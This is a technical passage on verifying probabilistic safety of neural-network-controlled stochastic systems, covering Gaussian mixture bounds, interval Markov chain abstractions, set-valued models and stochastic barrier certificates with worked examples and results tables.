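Covering an infinite space with finitely many cells requires some of them to be unbounded. This is harmless for total variation, which is at most 1 between any two distributions, so an unbounded cell adds at most its own probability to the error. Figueiredo and colleagues choose the inner region so that this contribution is far below their target error.

For Wasserstein distance, the error from the outer cell depends on how far its mass moves, so a small probability alone doesn't guarantee a small error. The cell contributes the integral of ‖x − c‖² over the cell, which is finite for a Gaussian and shrinks quickly as the inner region grows. In the running example, sending all mass beyond ±3 to zero would add about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to a mean square rounding error of 0.0033.

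To refine a grid, the 2024 algorithm first halves boxes until each holds about 1% of the probability. It then computes each cell's contribution to the total variation bound and cuts every cell above a threshold into 2ⁿ smaller ones, where n is the dimension. The results for one step of a two-dimensional polynomial system show what this costs:

| Noise variance | Components at first | Error bound | Components after 5 refinements | Error bound |
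|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0.020 | 31,070 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 124 | 0.061 | 59,660 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 115 | 0.205 | 112,994 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 127 | 0.471 | 127,220 | 0.020 |

In two dimensions, halving the error requires about four times as many components. At that rate, an error of 10⁻⁶ with noise variance 0.1 would require about 5 × 10¹¹ components.

Grids for the Wasserstein bound can be much smaller, because they only need to minimise an average distance. Adams, Alwash and Laurenti (2025), in *discretize_distributions*, present a Python package that builds them. For a single Gaussian it aligns the grid with the principal axes of the covariance matrix, so that the cell probabilities are easy to compute and the squared error is a sum over the axes,

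θ² = Σ λⱼ · e(nⱼ)²,

where λⱼ is the variance along axis j and e(n) is the error of the best n points for a standard normal variable. The package looks up these one-dimensional errors in a table and picks the best layout for the total number of points. With variances of 1 and 0.01 and four points, placing all four along the long axis leaves a squared error of 0.13, whereas a two-by-two grid leaves 0.37.

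Giving each component its own grid would waste points when many components in a mixture overlap. The package therefore groups components around the peaks of the density and builds one grid per group if their covariances share the same axes. Otherwise, it gives each component its own grid and then merges nearby points by weighted k-means clustering.

Merging introduces another error. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation* clusters the points after F has moved them and uses a linear program to compute the exact Wasserstein distance between the full and reduced lists. The full distance should be added to the new error after the slope factor is applied. The printed algorithm adds it before, which undercounts it when the loop contracts.

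### From distance to probability

Closeness in Wasserstein distance says little by itself about the probability of an event. Moving all the mass from just inside the safe set to just outside changes the distance hardly at all and the probability of failure completely. To get a probability bound, the analyst enlarges the unsafe set U by a margin r in every direction, which gives U_r. In the pairing of X and Y, X can be in U only if Y is in U_r or the two are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality,

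P(X in U) ≤ Q(U_r) + W/r,

where W bounds the mean distance. If W bounds the root mean square distance instead, the last term becomes W²/r². A large r makes the last term small but counts more of the mixture as unsafe, so the analyst tries several values and keeps the best.

For the running example, with the same cells of width 0.2 throughout, the bounds on the probability of being unsafe at a single step are:

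| Step | True value | Total variation | Mean distance | Root mean square distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.04 | 0.022 | 0.0012 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | about 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

At step 2, the mean distance is at most 0.025 and the best margin is about 1.3. The root mean square version does better because applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance gives a stronger bound.

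The last column bounds the largest distance between paired states, which is a stricter measure than the average distance used in the published recursions. Rounding moves a state by at most 0.1, and F never increases distances in this loop, so the paired states are at most 0.1 apart at step 2 and 0.9 apart at step 10. A margin of that size removes the W/r term, which accounts for the small chance that a pair is far apart even when the average distance is small.

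This requires small cells wherever the state might go with non-negligible probability, including far out in the tails. Sixty cells from −6 to 6 are enough here, but the same grid in four dimensions would have 13 million cells. The published methods use fewer points by placing few of them in the tails, where rare failures occur.

### Measured errors

The experiments cover small systems, only some of which contain a neural network. The total variation runs below use five refinements. In the Wasserstein runs, the size is the number of points, and an arrow marks compression to fewer points.

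| System | Dimension | Steps | Size | Distance | Bound at last step | Simulated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two starting clusters | 2 | 10 | refined grid | Total variation | 0.061 | – |
| Unstable polynomial | 2 | 7 | refined grid | Total variation | 0.099 | – |
| Dubins car (constant speed, steered heading) | 3 | 5 | refined grid | Total variation | 0.198 | – |
| One network layer | 3 | 50 | 100 | Wasserstein | 0.160 | 0.010 |
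| Mountain car | 2 | 50 | 100 | Wasserstein | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Four connected tanks | 4 | 50 | 100 | Wasserstein | 0.479 | 0.077 |
| Network model of a pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1,000 → 10 | Wasserstein | 0.355 | – |

For the linear system, Figueiredo and colleagues also bounded the probability of being in an unsafe region at each step and compared the bounds with results from 10,000 simulations. At step 6, the bound was 42.1% and the simulated value was 38.0%, which is close enough to be useful. At step 10, no simulated run was in the region, but the bound was 6.2%, nearly all of which came from total variation error.

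For the mountain car, the bound with the global Lipschitz constant reaches 99 after ten steps and 10¹⁴ after fifty, while local constants keep it to about 3. Even a bound of 3.18 hardly restricts the distribution, because the dynamics clip the noise-free state to a square of side 1.7, where no two points are more than about 2.4 apart. The bound for the network layer is more informative, since it stays at 0.16 while the layer's outputs range over a cube with a diagonal of 1.7.

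The pendulum model, which has two hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, is the system here that most resembles the loops in this report. Its error grows slowly but steadily, which *Formal Uncertainty Propagation* attributes to loose relaxations of the network. Increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000, with ten kept after compression, lowers the final bound only from 0.391 to 0.355. To reduce the W²/r² term to 1%, an analyst would have to enlarge the unsafe set by 3.55, which is more than the pendulum's starting distance of 2.2 from the origin. The bound still shows roughly where the mean of the state lies, because the means of two distributions can't be farther apart than their Wasserstein distance.

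### Use in predictive control

A controller can also use the mixture to choose its inputs. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, August 2026) puts the recursion inside a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and applies the first input of the plan. At every predicted step, the plan must satisfy each constraint with a given probability, which was 99% in the tests.

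For a constraint with a flat boundary, they turn the Wasserstein bound into a probability error without having to choose r. If the mixture's density in the direction of the constraint never exceeds M, moving the boundary by r changes the mixture's probability by at most Mr. Minimizing Mr + W/r over r gives an error of 2√(MW), but they use a sharper result, √(2MW). Because the noise is Gaussian, M is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The error shrinks only with the square root of W, so rare events require a very small W. In the running example, an error of 10⁻⁶ would require W to be below 6 × 10⁻¹³.

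The tests use only three points per step, with 20 noise sequences for each task. On a two-dimensional system with two obstacles and a ten-step plan, the controller never violated the constraints. Its average cost with single-peaked noise was 29.6, compared with 46.6 for a controller that approximates the state by a single Gaussian and stays too far from the obstacles. A controller that plans using 20 sampled scenarios had nearly the same cost, 29.8, but violated the constraints in some runs. Planning took 100 milliseconds on average, compared with 156 for the scenario method and 4 for the single Gaussian.

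On a three-dimensional robot model with two-peaked noise and a 15-step plan, the mixture controller violated its constraint by 0.07 on average and needed 483 milliseconds per plan. Prattis and colleagues attribute the violation to their theorem's two conditions, which are that the plan is carried out without replanning and that the mixture has enough components. The second condition is far from satisfied. For the approximation error to use only half of the 1% allowance, W would have to be below about 10⁻⁶, but three points leave a rounding error of about 0.04 for this noise. The good results in these tests are therefore evidence that the mixtures are accurate, but the proven bounds don't explain those results.

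### Covering the whole horizon

Each of these bounds applies to the state at a single time. The mixture and its distance from the true distribution don't show whether a trajectory was outside the safe set earlier and came back. The predictive controller's constraints have the same limitation, since the 99% requirement applies to each predicted step separately.

The sum of the single-step bounds covers the whole horizon, but it counts the accumulated error again at every step. For total variation in the running example, the sum is 0.04 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 1.8, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1.

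The analyst can avoid the repeated counting by adding a "failed" state to the model. Any mass that a mixture component places outside the safe set moves to "failed" and stays there. The total variation argument works for any transition kernel, so it still applies, and the error per step is no larger than before. The failure probability over ten steps is then at most the failed mass in the mixture plus a single accumulated error of 0.36. Finite-state abstractions use the same technique.

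This approach doesn't work for the Wasserstein recursion because the modified dynamics have no Lipschitz constant. For example, states at 2.99 and 3.01 are almost the same, yet one continues and the other has failed. The analyst instead has to add up the bounds for each step, choosing the best margin for each. The root mean square bounds from the running example add up to 0.16 over ten steps.

Limiting the largest distance between paired states makes the sum far smaller. With 600 cells of width 0.02 from −6 to 6, these states are at most 0.01 × (k − 1) apart at step k. The mixture's probability of being in the unsafe set or within that distance of it, summed over all ten steps, gives a failure bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is less than twice the true value and about a thousand times smaller than the 0.0041 from filtered ProbStars. But the running example has only one dimension, and in four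 dimensions a grid this fine would have 1.3 × 10¹¹ cells.

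## Interval Markov chain abstractions

An interval Markov chain is a finite-state random process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie between lower and upper bounds. If there are also actions to choose from, it is called an interval Markov decision process. The bounds account for the error from approximating the state. Gaussian mixture methods instead round the state to a point at each step and bound the error in a separate calculation.

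The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the safe set S into cells q₁, …, q_m, each of which becomes a state of the chain.
2. Enclose the noise-free map F on each cell by linear relaxation. This gives a region that contains every possible mean of the next state.
3. For each pair of cells, bound the probability of moving from the first to the second, over all means in that region.
4. Add one more state, "unsafe", which stands for everything outside S. The chain never leaves it.

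The chain then has m + 1 states. An algorithm that uses the worst-case transition probabilities within the bounds gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

### Transition bounds for Gaussian noise

Suppose that the noise components are independent with standard deviations σ₁, …, σₙ, and that the target cell is a box with sides [a_l, b_l]. From a state whose noise-free successor is the point μ, the probability of landing in the box is

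∏ [Φ((b_l − μ_l)/σ_l) − Φ((a_l − μ_l)/σ_l)].

Each factor depends on only one coordinate of μ, and it falls as μ_l moves away from the midpoint of [a_l, b_l] in either direction. If the enclosure of F on the starting cell is also a box, the analyst can find the extremes one coordinate at a time, without an optimisation program. The upper bound uses the value of μ_l nearest the midpoint, and the lower bound uses the end of its range farthest from it.

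Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, prove this rule and extend it to correlated noise. They whiten the noise and lay a grid of boxes in the whitened coordinates. Without this grid, every transition probability would be an integral over a general polytope.

The linear relaxation gives a tighter enclosure than a box, namely the convex hull of small boxes at the images of the cell's corners. The product above is log-concave in μ, so its minimum over the hull is at a corner, and a standard convex solver can find its maximum. But with 15,000 cells, each action has 225 million pairs, too many to solve one by one. Adams and colleagues use the surrounding box for nearly all of them and check the hull's corners only for the lower bounds on cells that overlap the enclosure.

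The unsafe state needs the probability of landing outside S. If S is a box, this is 1 minus the same product with S as the target, so its extremes follow from the same rule. (The published formula has the unsafe region where the safe set should be, evidently a slip.)

Unbounded Gaussian noise needs no truncation here because everything outside S is a single state, and Φ gives the full probability of entering it. Truncating the tails would count every large noise draw as a failure, but the interval chain does so only for draws that can carry the state out of S from its current cell.

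### Robust value iteration

Let V(k, q) be the bound on the probability of failing within k steps from cell q. It starts at V(0, q) = 0 for the safe cells and is always 1 for the unsafe state. Each step of robust value iteration computes

V(k + 1, q) = max Σ γ(q′) V(k, q′),

where the maximum runs over all admissible distributions γ, meaning those whose entries respect the intervals for q and add up to 1.

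This is a linear program, but sorting solves it directly. The method, known as O-maximization, lists the possible successors in order of decreasing V(k, q′), so that the unsafe state comes first. It assigns each successor its lower probability bound, then distributes the remaining probability from the top of the list, raising each successor to its upper bound before going on to the next, until the total is 1.

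An exchange argument shows that the result is the worst admissible distribution. Suppose an admissible distribution gives one successor less than its upper bound and gives another, with a smaller V, more than its lower bound. Moving a little probability from the second to the first keeps the distribution admissible and does not lower the sum. Repeating such moves produces the same distribution as the sorting.

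Soundness follows by induction on the number of steps. The claim is that p(k, x) ≤ V(k, q) for every state x in q, where p is the exact failure probability from the recursion. For k = 0 both sides are 0 in the safe cells and 1 outside. If the claim holds for k, then for any x in q

p(k + 1, x) = ∫ p(k, y) T(dy | x) ≤ Σ V(k, q′) T(q′ | x) ≤ V(k + 1, q).

The first inequality follows from replacing p(k, y) with the bound for the cell that contains y. The second holds because the true probabilities T(q′ | x) sum to 1 and lie inside the intervals, so they form one of the distributions over which V(k + 1, q) takes the maximum. A loose relaxation of the network widens the intervals, which can raise the bound but keeps it sound. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound on the failure probability in the same way.

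When the chain has actions, the recursion also selects the best action in each cell, still under the worst-case distribution. Adams and colleagues use this to choose between controllers and allow temporal-logic goals such as "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the target".

### The running example with three cells

Divide the safe set into a centre cell, |x| ≤ 1, and two outer cells, from 1 to 3 and from −3 to −1. On the centre cell both neurons keep a fixed sign, so F(x) = 0.5x exactly and the mean of the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. On the right outer cell the second neuron switches on at x = 2. The relaxation gives 0.5x ≤ F(x) ≤ 0.75x − 0.25, so the mean lies in [0.5, 2], which is again the exact range. These are the resulting intervals:

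| From | To the left outer cell | To the centre | To the right outer cell | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.0013 to 0.159 | 0.840 to 0.954 | 0.0013 to 0.159 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Right outer cell | 10⁻⁹ to 0.0013 | 0.0228 to 0.840 | 0.159 to 0.954 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0228 |

After one step of value iteration, the bound is 0.0228 for the outer cells and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the centre. In the second step, the successors of the centre are ordered with the unsafe state first, then the outer cells, then the centre itself. The upper bounds would allow a probability of 0.159 for each of the two outer cells, but at least 0.840 must stay in the centre, so only 0.16 can move outward. The two-step bound for the centre is therefore about 0.16 × 0.0228 = 0.0036. Continuing in the same way gives 0.098 for ten steps.

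Both bounds are loose. The true two-step probability is 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the two-step bound is about 40,000 times too high. The ten-step bound is lower than the 0.20 obtained by cutting off the noise tails, but higher than the 0.043 obtained from the probabilistic radius.

The abstraction is conservative because the chain records only which cell the state is in, not its position within the cell. A state that lands at 1.1 is treated in the next step as if it were at 3, from where it is nearly 50,000 times more likely to leave the safe set. The intervals do not cause this, since the loop can produce every worst-case distribution in the calculation, from x = ±1 in the centre cell and from x = ±3 in the outer cells.

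### What refinement gains

Smaller cells reduce this effect quickly. With nine cells of equal width, the bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ for two steps and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for ten. The ten-step bound is about a twentieth of the 0.0041 from filtered ProbStars, but still nearly 100 times the true value. With 27 cells, the two-step bound falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2.5 times the true value.

The bound depends on where the new cells go. Splitting each outer cell at |x| = 2 gives five cells and a two-step bound of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, over fifty times lower than with three cells. The bound falls because the abstraction no longer treats a state that drifts just past 1 as if it were on the boundary of the safe set.

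Splitting the centre cell at 0 instead makes the two-step bound slightly worse, raising it from 0.0036 to 0.0041. From the half with x between 0 and 1, the mean lies in [0, 0.5]. The probability of moving to the right outer cell is at most 0.159, when the mean is 0.5, and the probability of moving to the left one is at most 0.0228, when the mean is 0. No single state has both means, but the separate intervals allow both probabilities at once, so up to 0.18 can move outward. In the three-cell chain, the centre's lower bound of 0.840 prevented this, but the lower bounds of its two halves, 0.157 and 0.477, are too small to do so.

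Adams and colleagues state that the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrinks monotonically as the cells get smaller. In this example, the gap shrinks overall, but not with every split.

### Neural network dynamic models

Adams and colleagues applied the method to learned models of a process, in which each action selects one network, such as the model combined with one of several controllers. They start with a coarse grid and refine it in rounds. In each round, they split the cells with the highest scores, where a cell's score is the gap between its two satisfaction bounds times the total width of the probability intervals on transitions into it. They split each cell across the direction in which the network stretches it most, because that shrinks the enclosures of the two halves.

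| System | Dimensions | Actions | Layers × neurons | Cells at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear benchmark | 2 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car passing an obstacle | 3 | 7 | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Large networks | 5 | 3 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

For the car, a uniform grid as fine as the smallest cells would have had five times as many cells. Most of the small cells were around the corners of the obstacle. In five dimensions, a uniform grid of 15,000 cells would have been very coarse, with fewer than seven intervals per axis.

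The paper shows the bounds as coloured maps, not as numbers. For the car, the map marks the starting cells from which the car meets the goal with probability at least 0.95. For the five-dimensional system, Adams and colleagues report that the system almost always or almost never meets the specification from large parts of the domain.

The first half of that claim is hard to reconcile with their settings. The state must stay within ±0.4 in three coordinates, and the listed noise variance is 0.05 in each. Even from the best position, the probability that all three coordinates are within their limits after a single step is at most 0.80, so no start outside the target region could succeed almost every time. The list may give standard deviations instead of variances, in which case the limits would be eight standard deviations away.

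### Learned policies with random faults or random choices

Three studies apply related abstractions to controllers trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating an optimised policy. In each, a step has finitely many random outcomes instead of Gaussian noise, so the difficulty comes from the network and the cells rather than the tails of the noise distribution.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) considers actuators that sometimes fail. In its tests, an action is executed twice by mistake with probability 0.2. The algorithm splits each box of states until the network provably chooses a single action on every part, then computes the boxes that this action leads to, with and without the fault. The fault probabilities are known exactly, so the result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose choices represent the parts of the box. Taking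 the worst choice at every step gives the bound. The algorithm explores only boxes reachable from the starting region, not the whole safe set.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers policies that choose their actions at random. The network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities vary from state to state, so each action has a range of probabilities over a region of states, and the abstraction becomes an interval Markov decision process. Mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU with a binary variable, finds the exact range of every score over the region.

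An upper bound on the probability of one action combines its highest score with the lowest scores of the others. The printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest score instead, which does not give a bound. For two actions that both score exactly 0, it gives an upper bound of 0.27, but the true probability is 0.5. This is more likely a misprint than an error in the program, but if the program follows the printed formula, its bounds are unsound.

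*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) analyses networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks have four continuous inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each second, both aircraft accelerate in one of three ways with given probabilities. While a climb or descent advisory is active, the pilot's aircraft accelerates against it 20% of the time, to account for pilot error. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

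One method uses a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give in a cell. For each random outcome, it then finds all the cells the aircraft might reach and assigns the outcome's whole probability to the worst one. This removes the need for probability intervals, because only the destination of each outcome is uncertain.

These are the main results of the three studies:

| Study and system | State variables | Steps | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Time |
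|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker (2020), pendulum | 2 | 7 | about 225,000 | map only, 0 for some starts | about 50 minutes |
| Same, pole on a cart | 4 | 7 | about 75,000 | map only, near 0 for many starts | about 30 minutes |
| Bacci and Parker (2022), bouncing ball | 2 | 20 | 6,273 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Same, cruise control | 4 | 7 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 minutes |
| Same, pendulum | 2 | 6 | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 minutes |
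| Katz and colleagues, collision avoidance | 4 | 40 | not stated | 0.0605 | about 10 days |

In the 2022 study, the shape of the abstract states greatly affects how tight the bounds are. For the bouncing ball, the analysis with octagons proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, while boxes with the same settings give an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. Part of that looseness comes from a shortcut that merges a new region into an older one that contains it. Without the shortcut, the bound with boxes falls to 0.006, but the run takes 91 minutes instead of 30. For cruise control, seven steps was the longest horizon that finished within the three-hour time limit.

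Katz and colleagues show the effect of refinement most clearly on a smaller version of their problem, in which the other aircraft starts every encounter descending at 90 feet per second. They split a cell when the bounds for its possible destinations differ by more than a threshold:

| Splitting threshold | Cells | Seconds | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
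| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, also splitting where advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The first partition already had small cells wherever the network's advice changes, but the error from assuming a move to the worst cell at each step accumulated over 40 steps, so the upper bound on the probability of collision was 1. The bounds became useful only after the algorithm also made the cells small along the paths that lead to a collision. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have had 236 million cells.

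The bound of 0.0605 for the full problem is the maximum over all encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come close. For two aircraft in level flight, it is 0.0473. Probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulations at each of many starting points followed the same pattern and were somewhat lower, so the bound appears fairly tight. The bound is high because the pilot model is pessimistic and the starting state is the worst one. The analysis also found an error in how the networks had been generated.

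### The cost of dimension

A grid with κ intervals per axis has κⁿ cells in n dimensions, and a full table of transition bounds covers up to κ²ⁿ pairs of cells. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, illustrate this with a building whose heating keeps the room temperatures within limits. With 12 intervals per room, two rooms need 144 cells, three need 1,728 and four need 20,736. Even with more cells, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds grows from 0.031 to 0.066 to 0.150.

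Adaptive refinement works when the dangerous region is a small part of the safe set, as in the collision-avoidance networks, but Katz and colleagues note that the number of cells is still exponential in the dimension in the worst case. They consider their method unsuitable for controllers that take images as input.

### Noise that is not additive

The closed-form bounds require the noise to be added to F(x). If the noise multiplies the state or enters through friction, the next state from a given x is no longer Gaussian, and the product formula doesn't apply. Skovbekk and colleagues address this by partitioning the noise as well as the state.

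To bound the transition probabilities, we divide the noise space into pieces c with known probabilities P(c). For each starting cell and each piece, worst-case reachability gives a set that contains every possible next state. The probability of landing in a target region r is then at least the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set lies inside r, and at most the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set intersects r. Any tool that can enclose the next states of a network and its plant over a box of states and noises can compute these sets.

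If the noise is unbounded, one piece of its partition must cover everything outside a large box. Noise in that piece could send the state anywhere, so its probability counts towards the upper bound for every target, including the unsafe state. Enlarging the box can make this probability negligible. In one of their tests, Gracia and Lahijanian extend the box to seven standard deviations, which leaves a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹² outside it per step in two dimensions.

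The width of the pieces matters more. In the running example, the state can leave the right outer cell upwards only if the noise exceeds 1. If a piece boundary falls at 1, noise partitioning gives the same exit bound as the closed form, 0.0228. If one piece runs from 0.75 to 1.25, the whole piece counts as a possible exit and the bound rises to 0.067.

### Richer abstractions

Separate intervals bound the probability of each cell but omit what is known about several cells together, as the split centre cell showed. Gracia and Lahijanian restore this information in two ways.

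Their multi-interval Markov decision processes also put bounds on clusters, which are unions of cells that may overlap. In the running example, adding the two halves of the centre as a cluster restores the lower bound of 0.840 and returns the two-step bound to 0.0036. With clusters, sorting no longer finds the worst distribution, so each step requires solving a linear program for every cell.

Set-valued Markov decision processes avoid both intervals and linear programs. Each noise piece keeps its exact probability, and only the destination within its reachable set is uncertain. For a failure probability, the recursion becomes

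V(k + 1, q) = Σ P(c) · max V(k, q′),

where the sum runs over the noise pieces, and the maximum over the cells that the reachable set for q and c touches. This is the rule that Katz and colleagues used for a finite list of outcomes, extended to noise with a continuous distribution.

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued model is at least as tight as any interval or multi-interval model built from the same cells and noise pieces, whatever clusters the multi-interval model uses. The theorem does not cover intervals computed from the closed-form Gaussian formula, which need no noise pieces and can be tighter.

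They tested the models on three systems. The table gives the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success, followed by the minutes needed to compute the guarantees once the abstraction was built:

| System | Cells | Noise pieces | Intervals | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 (17) | 0.023 (57) | 0.020 (4.5) |
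| Unicycle with friction, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 (7) | over 6 hours | 0.260 (24) |
| Four rooms, 4 dimensions | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 (1.1) | 0.102 (110) | 0.021 (6.8) |

The set-valued model is tighter and faster than plain intervals in two dimensions. In three and four dimensions it is slower, because each reachable set touches more cells, but for four rooms it closes most of the gap. For the unicycle with friction, it raises the average guaranteed probability of success from 0.479 to 0.707, compared with a success rate of about 0.9 in simulation. These probabilities are all far from the range where failures are rare. A gap of 0.02 is small for a success probability near 1, but too large to distinguish one failure in a hundred runs from one in a million.

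### Factored abstractions

If the noise components are independent, the probability of landing in a box is a product of one factor per coordinate, as in the closed-form formula, so it is enough to store bounds on the factors. With κ intervals per axis in n dimensions, a flat interval model stores bounds for κⁿ destinations for each starting cell and action, while a factored model stores bounds for nκ intervals. This reduces memory by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n, which is 432 for 12 intervals per axis in four dimensions. Memory still grows exponentially with n because there are κⁿ starting cells, but the exponent is smaller.

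Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, use this structure when neither the dynamics nor the noise distribution is known. Their method requires recorded transitions (state, input and next state) and Lipschitz constants for every coordinate of the dynamics.

For each recorded transition that starts in a given cell, one method enlarges the observed next state into a box. The box's size is the Lipschitz constant times the distance from the recorded starting state to the farthest point of the cell, plus a similar term for the input. Every state in the cell would have landed in this box under the same noise draw. The method then counts, on each axis, how many boxes lie inside a given interval and how many touch it. The Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard confidence interval for proportions, turns these two counts into a lower and an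 upper bound on the transition probability.

Estimating fewer probabilities also makes each estimate tighter, because the permitted chance of error, β, is split among fewer bounds. On systems with up to four dimensions, Nazeri and colleagues report guaranteed success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than with a flat interval model learned from the same data, and memory use up to 23 times lower.

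The guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β over the recorded data, so it is weaker than a bound computed from a known model. The independence condition also excludes some systems, such as an aircraft hit by gusts that push it sideways and roll it at the same time, unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects. For additive Gaussian noise, whitening always provides such a change, and the same transformation turns the cells of Adams and colleagues into boxes.

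## Barrier certificates for stochastic systems

An interval Markov chain needs a table of transition bounds and a separate pass for every time step. A barrier certificate replaces both with one function B of the state, which acts as a risk score. The function must satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state.
- E[B(F(x) + w)] ≤ B(x) + β for every x in the safe set S.

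The failure probability over N steps is then at most η + βN. All four conditions concern a single step, so checking them once gives a bound for every N. Unbounded noise does not have to be truncated, because the expectation is taken over the whole Gaussian.

### Why the process stops at its first exit

The fourth condition does not limit growth outside S. A run that leaves S can return with a small value of B, which would hide the failure. The proof therefore uses a stopped process, which follows the loop until its first exit from S and then stays where it is.

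Let M(k) be the value of B at the stopped state at step k, plus β(N − k). While the state is in S, B grows by at most β on average and the second term falls by β, so the expected next value of M is at most its present value. After the state leaves S, B stays constant and M falls. M is therefore a non-negative supermartingale with initial value at most η + βN. If the run has failed by step N, the stopped state is unsafe and M(N) ≥ 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of failure by step N is at most E[M(N)], which is at most η + βN.

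*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) states the discrete-time theorem for the stopped process, as a corollary of a 1967 result by Kushner.

A second bound applies when B tends to shrink. Suppose that the expected next value is at most aB(x) + β, with a + β ≤ 1. Then

failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − η)(1 − β)^N.

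The proof shows by induction that p(k, x), the exact probability of failing within k steps from x, is at most 1 − (1 − B(x))(1 − β)^k. For k = 0 this expression is B(x), which is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 outside S. For the next step, averaging the expression over the next state gives at most

1 − (1 − aB(x) − β)(1 − β)^k.

Since a ≤ 1 − β, the first bracket is at least (1 − β)(1 − B(x)), which gives the extra factor of 1 − β. With the same η and β, this bound is at most η + βN.

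### Different barriers for the running example

The simplest barrier for the running example is B = x²/9. Its expected next value is (F(x)² + 0.25)/9. The expected growth is largest at x = 0, where it is 1/36, so β = 1/36 and the ten-step bound is 0.28. In the safe set, F(x)² is at most (4/9)x², so the second bound applies with a = 4/9 and the same β, and gives 0.25.

Steeper functions do much better:

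| B(x) | β | Ten-step bound, η + 10β |
|---|---|---|
| x²/9 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| x⁴/81 | 0.0028 | 0.028 |
| x⁶/729 | 0.00073 | 0.0073 |
| x⁸/6561 | 0.00030 | 0.0030 |
| cosh(6x)/cosh(18) | 0.000031 | 0.00031 |

For the last barrier, the controller halves x, and the Gaussian noise then multiplies the expected value of cosh(6x) by exp(4.5), or about 90. The expected one-step increase in the barrier is largest near |x| = 1.27. For a general barrier cosh(θx)/cosh(3θ), the maximum increase β is close to ¼ exp(θ²/4 − 3θ), which is smallest at θ = 6.

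The quadratic barrier is loose because it overstates the risk at moderate states. At x = 1.5, the quadratic barrier equals 0.25 and the cosh barrier equals 0.00012, while the chance of leaving the safe set in the next step is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Even the cosh bound is more than a hundred times the true ten-step value. Nearly all of this looseness comes from the class of functions searched, rather than from the four conditions. The exact function p(10, x) also satisfies those conditions. Its η is the true failure probability, and its β, about 3 × 10⁻⁷, is the largest probability, over all safe starting points, of a first exit at exactly step 11. Together they give a bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly twice the true value. This barrier isn't useful in practice, because computing p(10, x) already gives the true failure probability.

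### Sum-of-squares barriers for network models

For a system with a neural network, the search for a barrier certificate must be automatic. In 2022, Mazouz and colleagues used sum-of-squares programming to search for a polynomial certificate. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and a semidefinite program can be used to search for such a decomposition. To prove that a polynomial is non-negative wherever h(x) ≥ 0, but not necessarily elsewhere, one subtracts h times a sum-of-squares multiplier and tries to write the difference as a sum of squares.

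For example, with the barrier B(x) = x²/9, the quantity B(x) + β − E[B(F(x) + w)] equals x²/12 for |x| ≤ 2, which is a square. For x between 2 and 3, it equals (2x − 1)/9. This can be written as (2(x − 2) + 3)/9, a positive multiple of x − 2 plus a positive constant, so it cannot be negative when x ≥ 2.

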